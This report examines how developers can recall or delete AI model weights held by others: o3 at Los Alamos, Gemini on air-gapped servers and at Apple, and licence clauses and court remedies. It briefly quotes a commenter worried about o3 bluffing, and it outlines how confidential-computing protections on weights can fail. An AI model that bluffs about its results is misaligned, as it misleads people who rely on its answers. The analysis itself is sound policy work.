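Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, designs and maintains nuclear weapons. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on the lab's Venado supercomputer.

That May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights had to be carried in because the laboratory's computers aren't connected to the wider internet. Vox doesn't mention what happened to the briefcases. Unless the representative took them away or someone erased their contents, another copy of the weights would have remained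 at the laboratory.

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs the Venado computer. The contractor Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy in charge of the nuclear arsenal. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado and use the model from their desktop computers. Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's combined processor and AI chips, far more than one model needs.

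Scientists were using Venado for a wide range of research when the weights arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 28, 2025, it had moved the machine to a classified network, where o3 would help with work such as studying how plutonium ages. The same copy thus went from general science to weapons research within a few months. OpenAI knew this would happen, because the laboratory had announced the move in January.

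OpenAI described its continuing role as "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from researchers with clearances. It didn't claim to have any means of stopping the model, or to run a safety stack on Venado, as it later claimed to do for the Pentagon. On the published terms, OpenAI is in about the same position as Anthropic was with Claude Gov, because it can advise and object, but the laboratory has the weights, the chips and the staff.

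A developer could have a good reason to object. In a reply to van der Weij on LessWrong (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), a commenter worried about o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff about almost anything" and hoped that Los Alamos used the model only for tasks whose results the laboratory could check. Replacing o3 there with a less error-prone model requires somebody to carry in the new weights and the laboratory to decide to use them.

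Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory says in its announcements what happens to o3 once a newer model replaces it. The laboratory could delete the old weights as soon as the new model works, or it could have a sound scientific reason to keep them, such as rerunning an old analysis with the model that produced it. OpenAI has since signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy that OpenAI says creates a path to "potential follow-on agreements", so later models may come under different terms.

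The laboratory can't realistically send its copy back to OpenAI. Storage that has been part of a classified machine can't simply leave the building, because it may also contain weapons data. If the laboratory trained o3 further on classified material, the weights themselves could become secret, and OpenAI would then not be allowed to see or retrieve them. Vox writes that the results of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests are now "training data" for AI, though it doesn't report that anybody trained o3 on them.

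Venado's retirement may do more to remove its copy of the weights than any request from OpenAI. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that a supercomputer there now lasts three to five years. Venado began work in 2024, so the laboratory might retire it between 2027 and 2029, and would then have to wipe or destroy the storage to protect its own secrets. That would not remove any copy that staff had already moved elsewhere. The weights could, for example, be moved to Mission or Vision, two new machines that NNSA (2026) still described as planned in July.

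### What government testers receive

Government bodies also examine closed models to find out how dangerous they are. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Access can mean an account on the developer's own servers, which is enough for most tests.

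To learn whether a model helps with a cyberattack, for instance, a tester has to send it requests, preferably with the developer's filters switched off. The developer can allow this on its own servers without sharing the weights. It can then end the test by closing the tester's account, and the tester has nothing to delete except its records.

It is unclear whether either body has ever stored a closed model's weights. OpenAI's October 2023 statement that only Microsoft had OpenAI's weights doesn't settle this, because both bodies were created later.

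Los Alamos has both tested and used OpenAI's models. Before the installation on Venado, it worked with OpenAI to assess whether advanced models could help somebody make a biological weapon. It did not yet have the weights, so it presumably used OpenAI's service. It needed the weights only when it wanted the model to work with secret data on a closed machine. A tester would face the same problem if its questions were classified, as detailed questions about warhead design would be. The developer would then have to bring the model to the tester or use a classified cloud that already had a copy.

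The table sets these arrangements side by side. "Unknown" means that the published documents and press accounts described above don't settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Permitted use | How the developer could stop it | Duty to delete the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Pentagon networks, until October 2026 | Partner companies and the Pentagon | What Anthropic's usage policy allowed | No remote means | Unknown |
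| OpenAI's models on Pentagon networks | Unknown, but OpenAI runs the safety stack | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and weapons | Perhaps through the safety stack and cleared staff | Unknown |
| Google's and xAI's models on Pentagon networks | Unknown | Any lawful use | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Los Alamos | National security research, with review of use cases | No published means | Unknown |
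| Models under test at CAISI and the UK institute | Probably the developer | Testing | By closing the account, if the developer hosts the model | Unknown, and needless if the tester has no copy |

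## Licensees that run a model on their own machines

Google will install Gemini, its main family of AI models, on machines at a customer's own site through a product called Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). The buyers are mostly organisations that can't or won't send their data outside, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Google publishes its standard terms for the most isolated version, including what the customer must do with the models when the contract ends.

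### Gemini in the customer's building

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), by the head of the product at Google, describes two versions of it. The connected version uses a server that the customer owns, and Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version uses hardware that Google supplies and has no connection to Google.

Gemini became generally available on air-gapped GDC in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). The connected version entered public preview on September 3 (Google Cloud, *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes*, 2025). By the end of October 2026, customers with no internet connection could run Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models (Lagonsin, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, 2026).

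A customer for the connected version first buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA AI chips, in the exact configuration Google has certified. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The customer maintains the hardware, while Google "supplies, deploys, and manages" the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer therefore holds the weights, but Google controls the software that handles them.

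### How confidential computing protects the weights

Google relies on confidential computing to stop the server's owner from reading the weights. The usual design works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. The customer's disks then store a file that is useless without the key.
2. When the server starts, its processor calculates a hash of the software it is loading. A hash is a short number computed from an entire program, and changing one character of the program gives a different number. The processor signs the hash with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
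3. The server sends the signed hash to a checking service, which confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software the developer has approved. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. If the check succeeds, the developer's key service sends the key, packaged so that only the approved program can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside a confidential virtual machine, an area of memory that the processor closes to the server's own operating system and administrators. The customer can send questions and get answers, but no command returns the weights.

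If an administrator at a bank changes the program to copy the decrypted weights to a portable drive, the program's hash changes too, so the checking service rejects it and the key never arrives. The administrator still has the encrypted file.

The check has to include the AI chips as well as the main processor, because the chips need the weights to calculate answers. NVIDIA says confidential computing on its Blackwell chips lets model owners protect against "unauthorized access or tampering" when Gemini runs on a customer's premises.

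Google Cloud confirms in its documentation that the connected version uses confidential virtual machines and remote attestation, but doesn't explain how it stores or releases the key. The server must also stay connected to Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

Google presents this as a security check, but it would also work as an off switch. If Google refused to approve a server, the model there should stop in about half an hour, even if the customer objected. If Google also never released the key again, the effect would be much the same as cryptographic erase. Anthropic had no such off switch on the Pentagon's networks.

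This protection makes the model less reliable for the customer. A hospital that lost its internet connection for 31 minutes would also lose access to the model, even if its on-site server were still working.

### Who has the key when the machine is offline

Google can't run such a check on an air-gapped server. Someone or something at the site has to be able to unlock the weights so the model can restart after a power cut. That could be a hardware security module, a sealed device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them, or a Google employee who visits with the key. Google hasn't published which method it uses. Google Cloud advertises such modules and "Customer Managed Keys" for the air-gapped version, but it describes them as protection for the customer's data, which is separate from Google's weights.

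Once the key is at the site, Google can't withhold it remotely. It could make the key expire, so that the model stopped after, say, 90 days unless somebody brought a renewal. Google could then withdraw a model by not renewing the key, although it might have to wait up to 90 days. The server would need a clock that the customer couldn't turn back. A defence ministry might refuse this arrangement, since the Pentagon's stated complaint against Anthropic was that a supplier might gain an "operational veto".

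Google could also stop the model through its staff. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google offers its generative models only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", so its operators could presumably shut the model down or erase it themselves, as long as the site's owner let them in.

Companies other than Google sometimes operate the air-gapped platform. In India, the telecoms company Bharti Airtel sells it to defence and government customers, and Airtel's own teams manage it on site, independently of Google Cloud, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*. Airtel's platform includes analysis by large language models, which may be Gemini or open models that Google also supports on the platform, such as Mistral's. If Airtel is running Gemini, Google would probably need Airtel's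 help to remove it.

Cirrascale, a small cloud company in San Diego, makes stronger claims about a Gemini appliance that it began offering in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights stay only in volatile memory and that "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If somebody tampers with the machine, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) relays the same account.

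This is hard to reconcile with a server that works without a connection. If the weights existed only in memory, a power cut would leave the customer without a model until someone reconnected or replaced the machine. More likely, the machine also has an encrypted copy on disk, and only the decrypted copy disappears. The Dell server that Google specifies for the connected version has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, reserved for the virtual machines that serve Gemini. That is ample room for an encrypted model.

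Driggers also said that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, even when it is offline. Google that week described a connected version that runs on customers' hardware and an air-gapped version that runs on hardware Google supplies. Cirrascale may be selling a third variant that Google hasn't documented. Driggers was promoting a product then in preview, so his claims need confirmation from Google or an independent test.

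He says that for customers that never allow a connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server when a new version of Gemini comes out, and purges the old one. Cirrascale could remove the model the same way at the end of a contract, but a customer that had bought the server would have to agree to hand it over.

### The limits of the hardware

Chip makers designed confidential computing largely for customers who rent a machine and don't trust its owner. A developer that sends weights to a customer's site has a harder problem, because the customer is a potential adversary and keeps the machine in a private room for years. Security researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind in the laboratory, sometimes by working directly on the hardware. Manufacturers usually respond with fixes, but an air-gapped machine gets a fix only when somebody carries it in.

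Every step also depends on the manufacturer. If an attacker obtained the secret inside one genuine chip, a false report from that chip could pass the check. A flaw in the approved program could also leak the weights, since the check confirms only that the program is the approved one.

The hardware makes theft much harder. An ordinary bank probably has neither the skill nor the motive to attack it, but an intelligence service may have both. Encryption also doesn't limit what customers do with the model through the normal interface, so a customer that can't read the weights can still misuse the model.

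### What Google requires at the end

Google Cloud provides Gemini to air-gapped customers as a service, not as licensed software. They use it through an interface and may not download any part of it. Other models may come under a software licence, including fine-tuned models that Google lets the customer export. The licence allows a reasonable number of backup copies.

Google nevertheless makes the customer responsible for guarding the models. Only a reasonable number of staff with a legitimate need may have access. The customer must log that access, restrict external storage devices, escort visitors and track who has the disks. These duties suggest Google thinks customers might be able to reach a model file. If a customer breaches them, Google may immediately suspend or end that customer's use of the models.

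When a Google customer's use ends, the customer must "cease all use of Google Models and delete Google Models" from the hardware, its own systems and any other system it can access. For software, the customer must "delete all copies" when the subscription ends. A separate clause requires governments to "delete or destroy" any models when their order ends.

The Pentagon has an agreement with Google for classified networks. If the agreement includes that clause from Google's standard terms, the Pentagon must delete the models when its order ends. But the Pentagon had enough bargaining power to get its suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and it may have changed the clause as well.

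The published terms set no deadline for deletion, don't specify how thorough it must be, and don't require a certificate of destruction. Google applies the "Reporting Verification" provisions in the customer's main agreement to the security duties, so it may be able to check compliance with those duties. It doesn't explicitly extend the provisions to deletion.

Google's rights are weakest when the fault is in its own model. It can make a customer that runs the software itself switch to a corrected version, because the customer must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. But the terms don't require the customer to erase the old version then. Google can also withdraw a preview product at any time with written notice. For a finished product, it can end the customer's use over breaches, and for some breaches, such as using Gemini's output to develop a competitor, it only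 has to suspect one. It doesn't reserve a general right to recall a model because it has become worried about what the model can do.

### Deletion clauses from Meta, Mistral and Cohere

Other developers give users files they can open, and rely on the licence alone to control the files. The best-known example is Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1. Meta may end the licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". The licence also ends if the user sues Meta, claiming that the model infringes the user's rights.

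Mistral published Mistral Large 2 in 2024 under a research licence with a similar structure. A user whose licence ends must stop using the models and permanently delete every copy, expressly including derivatives (models the user made from Mistral's).

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to companies, released the weights of its Command R models in 2024 under a standard Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. The licence ends automatically if the user breaches it, and is restored if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. It has no deletion clause because its drafters wrote it for works such as photographs and articles, which licensors don't expect to recall.

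| | Google, air-gapped GDC | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Mistral, research licence | Cohere, Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the right | End of the subscription or order, or certain breaches | Breach, or suing Meta over the model | Breach, or suing Mistral over the model | Breach |
| Duty to delete | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline | None stated | None stated | None stated | Not applicable |
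| Fine-tuned versions | Covered, except adapters | Unclear | Covered | Not applicable |
| Backups | Covered | Covered by implication | Covered | Not applicable |
| Certificate | None in the published terms | None | None | None |
| Audit | Possibly, under the main agreement | None | None | None |

It is unclear how the Llama license treats fine-tuned versions, because users own the modifications they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. A fine-tuned model normally contains most of the original in slightly altered form. Meta could argue that the model is still partly Llama, and the user could argue that the license gave them ownership of it.

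Because Meta and Mistral published these weights, their deletion clauses are useful mainly against a company that uses the model openly and has a reputation to protect. Cohere and Mistral also install models privately for paying customers under individual contracts. Those contracts could include a deadline for deletion, a certificate that it was done and a right to inspect, but they are unpublished, and the public licences are a poor guide to their terms.

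### Four copies on a bank's disks

Birch, the invented bank, shows how Google's clause would work. Suppose Birch has used air-gapped GDC for three years with a Google model that it may store and fine-tune, and its subscription ends on March 31. It has four files:

- **The original**, on the GDC hardware. It is a model that Google trained and never released openly, so Birch must delete it.
- **A backup on another server.** Birch was allowed to make it, but that permission ended with the subscription. The server is a system that Birch can access, so this copy has to go too.
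- **A backup on a drive in a vault.** Nobody has plugged the drive in for a year, and Birch's lawyer might argue that a drive on a shelf isn't a "system". If Google licensed the model as software, the argument fails, because Birch must delete "all copies". If Birch received the model only as a service, it had no permission to make the backup in the first place.
- **The fine-tuned version**, which Birch trained on 200,000 letters from its customers. Google's definition of its models includes versions that customers have retrained, so Birch must delete this one as well. Google may not use it either, so the work is lost to both sides. Birch still has the letters and can train another model on them.

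Birch could have kept its changes if it had trained an adapter, a small file of changes that works together with the original model. Google doesn't count adapters among its models, so Birch could use the adapter again if it resubscribed.

Google would expect Birch to delete the files at once, but without a deadline Birch could say it needs a reasonable time. If its backup system erases old drives after 90 days, the vault copy might survive until the end of June. If Birch forgot about that drive, the published terms wouldn't require a signed statement that might have reminded someone of it.

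Mistral's clause would require Birch to delete all four files after a breach. Meta's would require it to delete the first three, though the parties could dispute whether it covers the fourth. Cohere's public licence would end Birch's permission to copy or share the files but would not require it to delete them.

### Apple and Gemini

Apple negotiated rights over Gemini that Google's ordinary customers don't get. On January 12, 2026, the companies announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google (2026)). Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple built to process its users' requests. Apple declined to comment on the terms, according to a CNBC report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership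 With Google* (2026).

In March, The Information reported that Apple had full access to Gemini inside its own data centres and could distil smaller models from it, which means training them to imitate Gemini's answers and reasoning. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* adds that the smaller models need far less processing power and can run directly on Apple's devices. Apple pays nearly $1 billion a year, according to Clubic's *Apple n'a pas juste acheté le droit d'utiliser Google Gemini*, a French account of the same report.

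Apple therefore almost certainly stores two kinds of weights. The first is its own models, which are built from Gemini. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that Apple said in June it had developed them with Google and adapted them for its devices and servers. The second is the full Gemini model, which Apple has on its machines if The Information is right. Neither company confirmed this in the January statement, and all accounts of it go back to one report.

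"Full access" might still not mean that Apple has a readable copy of the weights. Distillation needs only the large model's answers and reasoning, so Apple could do it with a sealed server like the ones Google certifies for other customers. Retraining Gemini into a new version would normally require access to the weights, directly or through Google's tools. Apple's use of Private Cloud Compute doesn't show whether it has a readable copy, because Apple designed that system to protect users' data from its staff, not to protect a supplier's model from Apple.

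The published reports call the deal "multi-year" but give no other information about how or when it ends. Google could plausibly ask Apple to delete the full Gemini model, since Apple would hold a limited number of copies in data centres it runs. The distilled models would be much harder to recall. Apple could replace them through a software update, but phones that never installed it would keep the old model. Apple would also have a reasonable claim to keep models it had paid for the right to make.

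Google's standard terms, by contrast, bar ordinary air-gapped customers from using Gemini's output to create similar models. If a customer did so anyway and its contract then ended, Google's deletion clause would cover Google's models and retrained versions of them, but probably not a separate model trained only on Gemini's answers. To act against that model, Google would have to sue for breach of contract.

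Apple is reducing its dependence on the deal by continuing to develop its own models. This is partly because Google tuned Gemini for chatbots and business software, which don't always match what Apple wants from Siri, its voice assistant. Once Apple's models are good enough, it would lose little by returning Google's weights if Google demanded them back, because it would already have taken most of what it wanted from them.

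### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, a Californian start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, licensed its models to Microsoft in March 2024. At the same time, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board. Reuters reported that Microsoft would pay about $650 million. Other press reports said most of that was for the licence and a smaller part was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

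Inflection survived as a company, and its new chief executive, Sean White, turned it towards selling AI to businesses. The licence wasn't exclusive, so Inflection could go on using and selling its models, and as their owner it still had the right to enforce the contract. Later that year, Britain's competition regulator decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared it.

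The companies never published the licence, so it isn't known whether Microsoft must ever delete the models. Inflection would have had trouble enforcing even a perfect deletion clause. To show that Microsoft had kept a copy, or had built a new product from one, it would have needed people who could recognise its model inside another company's system, and most of the people who had trained the model now worked for Microsoft. Inflection could have hired outside experts, but it would have been investigating a company whose cloud it planned to sell its models through.

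Inflection also had little reason to try. Its investors reportedly got their money back from Microsoft's payment, and a language model from early 2024 was soon far behind the best ones. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, neither company would have had a strong commercial reason to look for the remaining copies.

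## Whether a court would order a company to delete its copy

There is no public record of an American court ordering a licensee to erase a frontier model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that developers had suspended some users' accounts but had never sued for damages or an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) to enforce their terms. The best guide is therefore ordinary commercial law and cases about other software.

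Suppose Alder, the invented developer, gave the bank Birch a readable copy of its weights under a licence that costs $2 million a year. Alder then ended the licence, as the contract allowed, but Birch kept the file. Alder's lawyers would probably sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets together, because each claim has a different weak point. The federal law against hacking would probably not help, because Birch is using its own computers.

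### Breach of contract

Alder has to prove that it had a valid contract and kept its side of it, that Birch broke it, and that Alder suffered harm. American courts usually respond to a breach by awarding money. A judge orders specific performance, which makes the losing side do what it promised, only if money would be a poor substitute, such as when nobody can calculate the loss reliably, the winner can't buy a replacement, or the loser couldn't pay. The promise also has to be definite enough for a judge to enforce.

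Birch would argue that money is enough to compensate Alder. Alder still has its model and charges a known price for it, so if Birch runs the model for a year too long, it owes $2 million. Alder would answer that the fee doesn't cover the risk of a leak. If a Birch employee leaked the weights, Alder would lose control of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and no judge can work out in advance how likely a leak is.

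A return-or-destroy clause helps Alder because it gives the judge a specific promise to enforce. Without one, Alder could probably get an order barring further use of the model, but to have the copy deleted it would have to persuade the judge that a general promise of confidentiality includes a duty to delete. Many contracts also state that a breach would cause "irreparable harm". Delaware's courts often accept that statement as sufficient proof of the harm, while many federal judges treat it only as evidence.

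A liability cap can help either side. If the contract limits Birch's liability to one year's fees, Alder might recover only 1 per cent of a $200 million loss from a leak, which is a good argument that damages are inadequate. But some contracts make capped damages the only remedy, and Birch could then argue that Alder had given up the right to have the file deleted.

If the contract sends disputes to arbitration, private arbitrators decide the case. Under commonly used rules they can order Birch to delete the weights, and courts will overturn their decision only for serious faults such as fraud. But arbitrators can't hold anybody in contempt, so Alder would need a court to confirm the decision before Birch faced penalties for disobeying it. Alder could ask a judge for a temporary order in the meantime. The arbitrators' decision would not bind Cedar, whose building houses Birch's servers, because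 Cedar never agreed to arbitrate.

### Copyright

Copyright law has the most explicit rules on destroying copies. Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court forbid further infringement, and Section 503 lets it impound the disputed copies while the lawsuit is pending, according to the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2024). In its final judgment, the court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of the articles used to reproduce them.

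To get that far, Alder must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that Birch infringed it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own any copyright in their weights. Copyright protects human expression, but a training program calculates the weights, which may be purely functional, like the settings on a machine. The argument for protection is that people at Alder chose the data, the algorithm and the training settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether such choices are enough to make the trainers authors. Alder would normally have to apply to register its copyright before suing, so the US Copyright Office might decide the question before a judge did.

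The way a computer stores the weights is less of a problem. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a paper on whether models contain copies of the works they were trained on, argues that a stored copy need not look like the original if people can reliably recover the work from it. On this argument, a novelist who proved that Birch's weights contained her book could ask a court to have Birch's copy destroyed, even if Alder wanted Birch to keep it. The New York Times asked a court to destroy models containing its articles when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023.

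Even with a valid copyright, Alder would have trouble getting a court to order Birch to delete a file that Birch merely keeps. The owner's exclusive rights cover acts such as copying, adapting and distributing a work. In *Oracle USA, Inc. v. Rimini Street, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit noted that it had struck a ban on "access" to Oracle's source code from an earlier injunction because access alone doesn't infringe copyright. Birch would infringe if it ran the model, because each start copies the weights into memory, which courts in the western states have treated as copying since 1993.

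Birch might have a defence if it owned its copy, because the owner of a copy of a computer program may make the further copies needed to run it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2024) that calling a contract a "licence" doesn't settle who owns the copy. A court also looks at limits on transfer and use, whether the customer paid a significant sum for a program made solely for its benefit, and whether it could use the program "forever". A bank on a yearly subscription would fail this test, but a licensee that had paid for a custom model with a perpetual licence might pass.

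Copyright does protect the software that usually comes with the weights. Alder could probably have that deleted, but Birch might be able to run the model with free software instead.

The doubt about copyright could also weaken the contract claim. Henderson and Lemley note that some courts won't enforce a contract term against copying something copyright doesn't protect, on the theory that federal law overrides the term. This is a serious problem for public licences such as Meta's. Alder has a stronger claim because it handed over a secret in confidence, and courts have generally enforced promises to protect secrets.

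### Trade secrets

Trade secret law fits closed weights better, because it doesn't matter whether a person or a program produced them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Alder must also show misappropriation, which for a former licensee means disclosing or using the weights without consent, despite a duty to keep them secret or limit their use.

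Birch could again reply that it got the file lawfully and is only storing it. But a court may also act against threatened misappropriation, and Birch's refusal to delete a file it has no right to use looks like a threat. The Act lets the court order "affirmative actions" to protect the secret, which could include deletion. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also order property seized without warning. That might work for a drive in an office, but probably not for copies spread across a cloud.

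Alder can share a trade secret with ten companies without losing protection for it, as long as each has promised to keep it confidential. A gap in any of those contracts could weaken Alder's case against all ten. If the cloud company that hosts Alder's model promised confidentiality for only three years after its contract ended, and those years have passed, Birch could argue that Alder had stopped taking reasonable measures to protect the secret. Some courts have accepted similar arguments. Alder would also look careless if it had let another licensee keep old weights for years without complaint.

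If somebody posts the weights online and they spread, they are probably no longer a trade secret. Alder might still win damages from whoever leaked them, but a judge would see little point in ordering Birch to erase its copy.

### The four-part test for an injunction

Winning one of these claims would not automatically entitle Alder to a deletion order. In 2006, in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the US Supreme Court rejected the practice of almost automatically granting injunctions to patent owners who had won their cases. A plaintiff must show four things:

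1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies can't adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order.
4. The order would not harm the public interest.

Federal courts now apply the test well beyond patents, and judges ask similar questions before ordering specific performance of a contract.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied it to NSO, an Israeli spyware company, in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025). NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and used WhatsApp's servers to install spyware on users' phones. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that without an injunction NSO would be "like a safecracker who still has all his tools", because it still had information it was never entitled to. Judge Hamilton found irreparable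 injury, relying on NSO's repeated efforts to get around WhatsApp's defences and on how hard the spyware was to detect.

NSO had objected that an injunction could put it out of business. Judge Hamilton granted one anyway and ordered NSO to delete data, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Court orders NSO Group to stop using spyware against WhatsApp*. Her order that November bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, collecting data from the service or building software that interacts with it, Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025) reported.

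Alder could make the same argument about detection, since it can't see what happens on Birch's servers. But Birch never broke into anything, so the result would depend much more on why Alder wants the file deleted.

In a dispute about money, Alder's weakest point is irreparable injury, because a developer that sells a model to anyone who pays will struggle to show that money could not compensate it. The balance of hardships favours Alder if Birch has already moved to another model, because erasing the old one would barely affect Birch. Judges regularly order people who leave a company with its confidential files to return or erase them. If Alder had a return-or-destroy clause and the weights were still secret, a judge would probably order deletion. Without the clause, and if the model were two generations old, Birch might only have to pay and stop using it.

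Suppose Alder discovers that the model gives usable instructions for attacking water systems. The public interest would strongly favour deletion, but Alder would have to show irreparable injury to itself, not to the public. It could rely on the WhatsApp case, in which Judge Hamilton treated the invasion of users' privacy as a harm to WhatsApp's business because WhatsApp sells privacy. Birch might reply that it uses the model to catch fraud, and a judge could give it a few months to install a replacement. If the licence were still in force, Alder would have no breach to sue over, however dangerous the model was.

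### How a court policed deletion at Rimini Street

The closest precedent in software is Oracle's 2010 copyright suit against Rimini Street, a company that maintains Oracle's business software for Oracle's customers. A jury awarded Oracle $35.6 million in 2015, and a 2018 injunction barred Rimini from, among other things, copying Oracle's PeopleSoft software onto its own systems.

In a second case, *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc.* (2023), Judge Miranda Du of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada ordered Rimini to "immediately and permanently delete" certain PeopleSoft copies, updates and tools. She listed 33 files by name, six of them variants of a single file, and gave Rimini 60 days to report under oath how it had complied.

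In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit threw out the parts of the order that Rimini had challenged. Its main reason was that Judge Du had treated Rimini's own files as infringing just because they worked only with Oracle's software, when an infringing adaptation has to incorporate some of the original. It also held that the licence for another Oracle program didn't prohibit a maintenance company from having a copy. The two companies settled in 2025.

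An order to delete Alder's original weights would be easier to justify than one to delete Rimini's files, because Birch received the weights from Alder and didn't change them. Birch's fine-tuned version keeps most of the original, so it would be easier to connect to Alder than Rimini's updates were to Oracle. But Alder might not have any copyright in the weights. Alder could avoid that problem with a contract that expressly covers fine-tuned versions.

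The older injunction shows how much work it takes to check compliance. Oracle spent 18 months gathering evidence. The judge identified ten possible violations, held a seven-day trial and found Rimini in contempt on five. One finding concerned PeopleSoft files that customers had emailed to Rimini, in two cases without being asked. Rimini's staff should have quarantined the files at once, but in two of three instances they forwarded them to colleagues and saved them on shared drives.

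The judge ordered Rimini to pay Oracle's legal fees plus $630,000, made up of $100,000 for each of six wilful violations and $30,000 for one that wasn't wilful. The Ninth Circuit upheld four of the five contempt findings and sent the sum back for recalculation. Penalties of this size would not deter a large company from keeping a valuable frontier model, though a judge can raise them until the company obeys.

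The appeals court also noted that judges may not punish a merely technical violation, or conduct based on a good-faith, reasonable reading of the order. If Birch searched honestly but missed one drive in a vault, it might avoid a penalty even though the weights still existed.

### Licences that Alder can't end

These claims become much weaker if Birch still has a right to the weights. Under an irrevocable licence, or one with years left to run, Alder must show that Birch broke a term whose breach allows termination. Otherwise Birch can keep the file, and Alder may be in breach for demanding it back. Breaking a term doesn't always support a copyright claim. In the western states, the term has to limit the scope of the licence and concern one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. If Birch only failed to send Alder its monthly usage reports, Alder could sue for breach of contract but not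 for infringement.

Birch can be even better protected if Alder goes bankrupt. The trustee who manages Alder's affairs for the creditors may "reject" contracts that cost more than they bring in, and in 1985 a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt company could end a licensee's rights this way. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. Under that section, Birch may either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep the rights it had before the bankruptcy for the rest of the term, including any extension the contract entitles it to.

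If Birch keeps its rights, it must go on paying royalties and can't deduct from them what Alder owes it. It can't make the trustee supply updates or support, but if the contract entitled it to a copy of the weights that it hadn't yet received, it could demand that copy from the trustee. Section 365(n) covers trade secrets as well as copyrighted works, so the doubt about copyright in weights matters little here. A buyer of Alder's models who wanted Birch's copy deleted would probably have to pay Birch to do it.

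If Birch is the one that goes bankrupt, the law automatically halts most actions against its property. Alder would probably need the bankruptcy court's permission to end the licence or insist on deletion, and Birch's creditors might see the licence as something to sell.

### Copies abroad and copies kept as evidence

A copyright owner that wins an injunction in one state can enforce it anywhere in the country, according to the notes to section 502 in the U.S. Code. An American court with authority over Birch can also order it to erase a copy in Frankfurt. If the copy belongs to a German company with no American business, Alder would probably have to sue in Germany. Foreign courts often enforce American judgments for money but seldom enforce American injunctions.

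Arbitration is useful here because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. The Defend Trade Secrets Act can also reach conduct abroad if someone did something in the United States to further the misappropriation. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2024 in Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios.

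The duty to preserve evidence can also delay deletion. It begins as soon as a party expects a lawsuit, and Birch's servers may hold the best evidence of what it did with the weights. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep saving new ones for about four months. In Alder's case the judge could have a neutral expert keep one sealed copy while Birch wiped the rest, and that copy might exist until the last appeal ended.

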